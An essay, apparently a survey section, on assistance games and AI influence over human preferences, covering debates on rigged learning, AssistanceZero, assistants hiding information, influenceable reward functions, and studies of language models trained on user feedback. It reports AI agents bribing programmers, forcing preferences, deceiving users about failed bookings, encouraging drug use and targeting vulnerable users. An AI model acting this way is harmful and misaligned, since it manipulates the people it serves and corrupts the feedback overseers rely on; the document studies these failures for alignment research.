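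Christiano thought nobody would naturally build this model, because a designer would treat the user's words as an effect of what the user already wants, which the robot cannot change. He could not construct any Bayesian agent that manipulates people this way, even with a badly mistaken model. For example, if an agent wrongly assumes that people's answers are always true and takes a forced answer at face value, it does not recognise its own effect on the answer, so it has no reason to force one.

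Armstrong replied that such an agent can still behave as if it were manipulating people. For example, the agent might threaten someone with a gun and tell them to report that they are perfectly happy. An agent with a sensible model of people would conclude that the person is lying, but one that assumes people are rational would conclude that the person enjoys being threatened.

Rohin Shah took a position close to Christiano's in comments on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* He argued that an assistance game has a true reward function by construction, so an optimal policy's beliefs about it must obey conservation of expected evidence. A policy that rigs its learning violates this rule, so it cannot be optimal. Shah also discussed a designer who solves a game that assumes Boltzmann-rational people, then uses the resulting policy with real people. The policy would learn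 the wrong preferences and act on them, but it would not choose its actions to reach a convenient conclusion.

Armstrong answered with the example of the AI that may not operate on a patient without consent. It has a reason to pressure the patient to consent even if it has known θ from the start and so has no uncertain beliefs about θ to influence.

Shah agreed that one can describe any behaviour as maximising some sufficiently complicated reward function, so a designer must choose the prior and the update rule carefully. A bad choice may lead the agent to behave badly, but Shah saw no reason to expect the agent to rig its learning as a result. Shah did not claim that writing down an assistance game makes an agent safe.

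The cake-or-death agent that could bribe its programmer illustrates both positions. As before, it can bake one cake or kill three people, and a bribed programmer says "death" 90% of the time. The prior now contains three candidates: that cake is right, that death is right, and that whatever the programmer says is right. The third has probability p, and the other two are equally likely. An honest answer is equally likely to be "cake" or "death", so asking without a bribe is worth 2 for any p.

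A bribed answer still gives no evidence about which candidate is right. For p up to one half, the best plan with a bribe is worth 1.5 + 1.2p, so the agent will offer the bribe if p is above about 0.42. Shah was right that the agent is not rigging anything, but it does bribe the programmer, as Armstrong feared.

Shah shows that an optimal policy will not rig its learning relative to the game's prior. Armstrong's examples show that manipulative behaviour can still arise through a compound reward function or a false choice model. Both think it is unsafe for the choice model to assume that people are rational.

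Armstrong grants that the game is slightly safer than inverse reinforcement learning, because a person who takes part can object. But a very capable agent could predict the objection, and its actions would then depend entirely on the assumptions that link behaviour to wants. Hadfield-Menell raises a related concern about the prior. If a robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot may keep making mistakes indefinitely.

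### A building assistant in Minecraft

Previously, researchers had solved only small assistance games, typically with ten or fewer possible reward functions. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without knowing what the house should look like. Both players gain 1 point when either one correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 point when either makes a mistake.

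If the person's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant means solving an ordinary POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about the house were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. One neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant, and estimates how well the game will go. A tree search uses these outputs to compare possible sequences of actions, as in the chess and Go program AlphaZero. The table shows results with a simulated person, averaged over 1,000 runs with houses that were not used to train the assistants.

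| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO counted only the points from the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself. A shared reward removes that incentive.

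Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how the person chooses actions, and the model used greatly affected the quality of the assistant. Two of the models assumed that people act nearly optimally, and one of these treated people as approximately Boltzmann-rational. Both predicted real players' actions badly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of real players, based on only 18 recorded sessions from five people.

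Sixteen people then built the same house alone and with each of three helpers: AssistanceZero, an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest.

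This is good evidence that large assistance games are solvable, but weaker evidence about learning what people want, because participants had an exact goal that never changed, a target house that the game could display as a transparent blueprint. The method also finds the best response to a fixed model of the person rather than solving for both players' policies together.

### When the assistant hides information

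In the original game, both players see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of it, which makes finding the optimal pair of policies extremely hard again. They asked whether an assistant that shares the person's goals would ever hide information from that person.

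The assistant might hide information from the person to pass on what it knows. Suppose a person has to pick one of several versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which versions will work on their computer. If the assistant cannot send messages but can remove items from the list, its best policy is to remove the versions that will not work. Emmons and colleagues proved that if the assistant can send messages freely, or has no private information, at least one optimal pair of policies for the assistant and the person involves no such hiding.

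An assistant may also hide information to learn about θ. In another example, a person cares strongly about whether a computer is built for graphics processors, and only weakly about the brand of its ordinary processor. They are choosing between two machines without graphics processors, and the assistant will later choose machines for them. If the assistant makes one of the two look like a graphics machine, the person's choice reveals their strong preference. An unriggable learning process does not prevent this, because the deception gives the assistant accurate evidence about θ. Free communication in both directions removes the need to hide information.

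The third reason comes from the Boltzmann-rational model. A person chooses between two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, and a summary says only which setting is better. With β = 1, a person who reads the manual chooses correctly 73% of the time when the better setting is worth 1, and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average value of 3.86. A person who reads the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4 and chooses it 98% of the time, for an average value of 3.93. The assistant should therefore withhold the manual. This advice is sound only if people do make more mistakes when they know that little is at stake, as the model implies.

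Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, each with one quality that the person could see and another that the assistant might see. When the assistant saw nothing useful, hiding products only did harm. The more it saw, the more products it should hide, though hiding too many made less use of what the person knew. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which made the choice for them.

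### Guarantees when both players are learning

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each round, the person sees the current θ and acts, then the assistant sees that action and responds. The assistant also sees how much reward they earned.

Even with ten possible values of θ and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. The algorithms avoid searching them all by treating the assistant's policy as a menu, where each item is an action the person could take and the assistant's response to it. The person picks the best item for the current θ. Each new item adds less value as the menu grows, and efficient approximation methods exist for problems with this property.

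The average reward per round eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction. After T rounds, the total shortfall from the 63% mark is at most of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms, so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code the person can use to signal which policy the assistant should use next, halving the shortfall takes only about four times as many.

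These guarantees depend on strong assumptions about the person. The person must change policy rarely, so that the assistant has time to adapt, and must choose each new policy by running an algorithm that optimises for both players. θ may change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved fundamental limits on learning to assist when θ can change in response to what the players do.

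## People whose preferences change during the interaction

In most of the models described so far, a person's reward function exists before the agent starts learning it. In a comment under *Reward function learning*, Armstrong writes that when an AI asks people what they want, the AI learns about their preferences, and the people both learn about their own preferences and form new ones.

Suppose the household robot asks whether to cook or wash, and its owner says "cook". The owner may have wanted pizza all along, may have realised this only when asked, or may have had no view and picked the first option mentioned. The robot hears the same word in all three cases. Armstrong thinks that AIs cannot avoid creating preferences, because people's existing ones are messy, contradictory and incomplete. But an AI could also manipulate people by creating preferences, and Armstrong knows of no clear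 concept that separates manipulation from helping people sort out what they want.

### Heroin and strawberries

In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong imagines an AI that has worked out five facts about a person.

1. If the AI asks at the start whether they want heroin, they will normally say no.
2. If it gives them heroin and then asks, they will normally say yes.
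3. Some ways of phrasing the first question would get a yes.
4. Some ways of phrasing the second question would get a no.
5. The first answer is easier to reverse than the second.

If the AI also assumes that the person knows a fixed reward function and is trying to communicate it, it needs a reward function that explains all these answers. The first two facts are enough to show the problem. In the table, people give the answer that fits their reward function 90% of the time, and the AI initially considers three candidate reward functions equally likely.

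| Candidate | "No" before heroin | "Yes" after heroin | Both answers | AI's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wants heroin | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Always wants heroin | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Wants heroin only after having had it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Even if the third candidate started at 10%, with the rest split equally between the other two, two answers of each kind would raise it to 90%. Armstrong writes a reward function of this sort roughly as

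R(hₙ) = I_asked(hₙ) · R_no heroin(hₙ) + I_forced(hₙ) · R_heroin(hₙ)

Here I_asked is 1 if the AI asked first, and I_forced is 1 if it gave the person heroin before asking. This reward is a single, fixed function of the history, so it satisfies the AI's assumption. If respecting a refusal scores 1 and supplying a willing user scores 10, the best plan is to force heroin on the person and then supply more. This plan does not involve the kind of rigging Armstrong and Shah argued about, because the AI's inference and its plan are based on the same facts.

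Armstrong argues that being Bayesian makes the problem worse. A cruder agent could ignore anything people say after it has forced something on them. A Bayesian agent that knows people choose heroin once they have been given it has to explain that fact, even if it has never given anyone heroin. A choice model in which heroin distorts people's answers would stop the agent from inferring that they want heroin, but someone has to supply that bridging assumption.

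An AI that has asked about heroin and been told "no" can no longer take the I_forced branch. But heroin is only one example of a general pattern: people can come to endorse things they would have wanted to avoid. Armstrong expects a capable AI to learn this pattern long before it has asked about every example, and it could then exploit one it has not asked about.

In the second case, someone feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries and says, correctly, that they would not enjoy them. The AI knows that after a few tries strawberries would become their favourite food. It talks them into trying some, and they come to love them. This seems fine, but the person's answers follow the same pattern as with heroin, "no" before and "yes" after, so the calculation in the table would be the same.

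Most people would accept mild persuasion about strawberries but reject forced heroin. They would also reject an AI that prevented their tastes from ever changing. Armstrong warns that forcing and arguing may be almost the same for a very powerful AI. An argument certain to work leaves a person little more choice than force does. Armstrong concludes that the AI needs assumptions that include our own judgements about what separates the two cases. Shah agrees that assistance games, with their fixed reward function, do not come close to solving this problem.

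### Separating the questions from the plans

A commenter under *Reward function learning* thought that manipulation is a big problem only if the agent models how its actions will affect people's answers. The commenter proposed splitting the agent into two parts. One learns values by fitting a function to situations that a person has scored, and the other acts on the current best guess and stays open to whatever changes people make. The value-learning part does not need to forecast the new preferences people may form along the way. Similarly, Netflix cannot base recommendations on someone's Blockbuster rentals unless it uses Blockbuster's data.

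The value-learning part would ask the questions with the highest value of information. Armstrong objected that this could encourage manipulation. If some series of questions would lead to the conclusion that the person wants a lobotomy and a life of drugged pleasure, the answers would be very informative, so the AI would look for such a series. The commenter replied that an answer the AI can predict is not informative, and that if the value-learning part obeys conservation of expected evidence, no series of questions can, by its own estimate, raise the score of a lobotomy on average. Armstrong pointed out that this is the definition of an unriggable process, and that the whole problem arises when a designer treats a person's answer as an endorsement rather than information.

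The proposal removes a reason to steer people, but the robot's questions can still change their preferences. If the robot asks about strawberries so often that its owner tries some and likes them, the value-learning part will record that the owner always liked them, because it cannot represent a change caused by the robot's questions. The commenter also conceded that the approach fails if the AI becomes confident in badly wrong beliefs about what people want.

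### When the reward function is part of the changing state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent such changes explicitly. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, consists of

- a set of world states s and a set of actions a;
- a set of "cognitive states" θ, which cover anything that affects how a person judges an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions;
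- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state;
- the probability P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) of the next world state and the next cognitive state.

Unlike in most assistance games, the agent's actions can change θ. Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows every reward function and how its actions affect θ, so better learning would not remove the difficulties they find.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob rates doing nothing 10 and the conspiracy theories −100, while converted Bob rates doing nothing −100 and the conspiracy theories 100. For a three-step run that starts with natural Bob, the table applies each of the eight objectives they compare.

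| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Always do nothing | Always show theories | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Bob at the start | 30 | −300 | Nothing |
| Real-time | Bob at each step | 30 | 100 | Theories |
| Final | Bob at the end | 30 | 300 | Theories |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the AI | 30 | −300 | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Bob at each step, but the AI may not change him | 30 | Forbidden | Nothing |
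| Myopic | Bob now, for one step only | 10 | −100 | Nothing |
| Privileged | A version of Bob chosen by the designer | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob | Allowed | Forbidden | Nothing |

The real-time objective resembles Armstrong's volatile value function, and the final objective resembles his defended function. Armstrong had a good reason to use an agent's final beliefs when the agent had only become better informed. That reason doesn't apply to Bob's final judgement, because the AI produced it.

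Carroll and colleagues give a second example, with exactly the same numbers, that counts against choosing an objective that leaves Bob alone. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Any objective that gets Diana to exercise also converts Bob. The two cases have the same structure, as do the heroin and strawberry cases, so no rule based only on structure can treat them differently.

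The cautious objectives have other faults. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the initial objective keeps him one, whatever he might later prefer. Derek wants to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. The initial, natural-shifts and myopic objectives all lead him into poetry, where he loses 10 at every step, judged by his new preferences. The natural-shifts objective, which resembles counterfactual learning with an inactive default, also does not aim to help people improve beyond what they would have become anyway.

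Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which allows a policy only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This permits some influence. If Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and undecided Taylor, cook Taylor and teacher Taylor all agree that staying undecided is worst, the AI may encourage either career. In most of the examples, though, the only allowed policy is to do nothing.

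A supporter of the real-time objective could reply that converting Bob is right if the numbers are right, and that natural Bob should have reported a larger loss if he minded more. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could then raise his own numbers, and the two could continue this way indefinitely. They also give a case where the real-time objective favors influencing a person even though the person prefers inaction both before and after the change. Before the change, the person gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence. Afterward, the person gives them 25 and 20. Inaction throughout earns 15 over three steps, but influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the AI chooses to influence the person.

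Planning fewer steps ahead does not reliably help. In Bob's case, the real-time objective favours conversion only in runs of three steps or more. But a recommender that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, which brings an immediate reward but reduces the user's trust later.

Including θ in the state and writing a single reward function does not help either, because the designer still has to decide whose judgement counts. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests distinguishing legitimate preference changes, such as those that come from deliberating over all the information, from illegitimate ones, which an AI might ignore. Making this distinction requires knowing why a preference changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

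### Language models trained on user feedback

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already approximate some of these objectives. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time resembles the real-time objective. Training a language model on people's ratings of its answers resembles the final objective, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training a model on user feedback can produce. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst. The 128,000 opening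 prompts covered therapy, bookings, political questions and advice about risky activities.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use when users wanted approval for it, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. When users were undecided about something harmful, it left out the drawbacks and made them much more likely to go ahead. In a further test in the therapy setting, where only 2% of users would reward harmful answers, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved well with almost everyone else. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, also became much more harmful.

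Safety examples had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Removing harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking task it replaced lying with subtle attempts to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little change.

Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as to a person's values. Their experiments are strong evidence that models trained this way can learn to exploit weaknesses in feedback, but weaker evidence about preference change, since the users were simulated and the conversations had only one or two turns. The experiment with undecided users comes closest to showing preference change, but the researchers acknowledge that its setup was unrealistic.

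Evidence from deployed systems suggests that the incentive remains. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not establish. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage them.

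In about 50 cases, users adopted elaborate false beliefs, and most expressed continued belief in them rather than regret. In about 50 other cases, users sent personal messages that the AI had drafted, and often regretted it immediately. Under the final objective, many of the cases of false belief would count as successes.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat model developed to increase how much people used it. Most of the publicly released versions increased use. In version 12, the developers optimised too hard. The reward model for user conversations scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers then aimed to keep that rate below 65%, and engagement recovered. They used predicted thumbs-up ratings to select training examples, but considered using such signals in reinforcement learning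 an open problem. Engagement figures cannot show whether users got more of what they already wanted or came to want more.

The most direct evidence of changed preferences comes from randomised trials with 3,534 people in the UK. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activations to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. They assigned 2,028 participants to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks, and the rest talked to one only once.

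In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet participants' sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. This growth came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The relationship-seeking versions also made people more likely to intend to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to mental or social health.

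The trials show that people can want an interaction more while enjoying it less. An agent that inferred reward from people's wish to continue would conclude that these conversations were becoming more valuable to them, even as their ratings fell. The researchers set the model's behaviour themselves, so the trials do not show that training on feedback would produce that behaviour.
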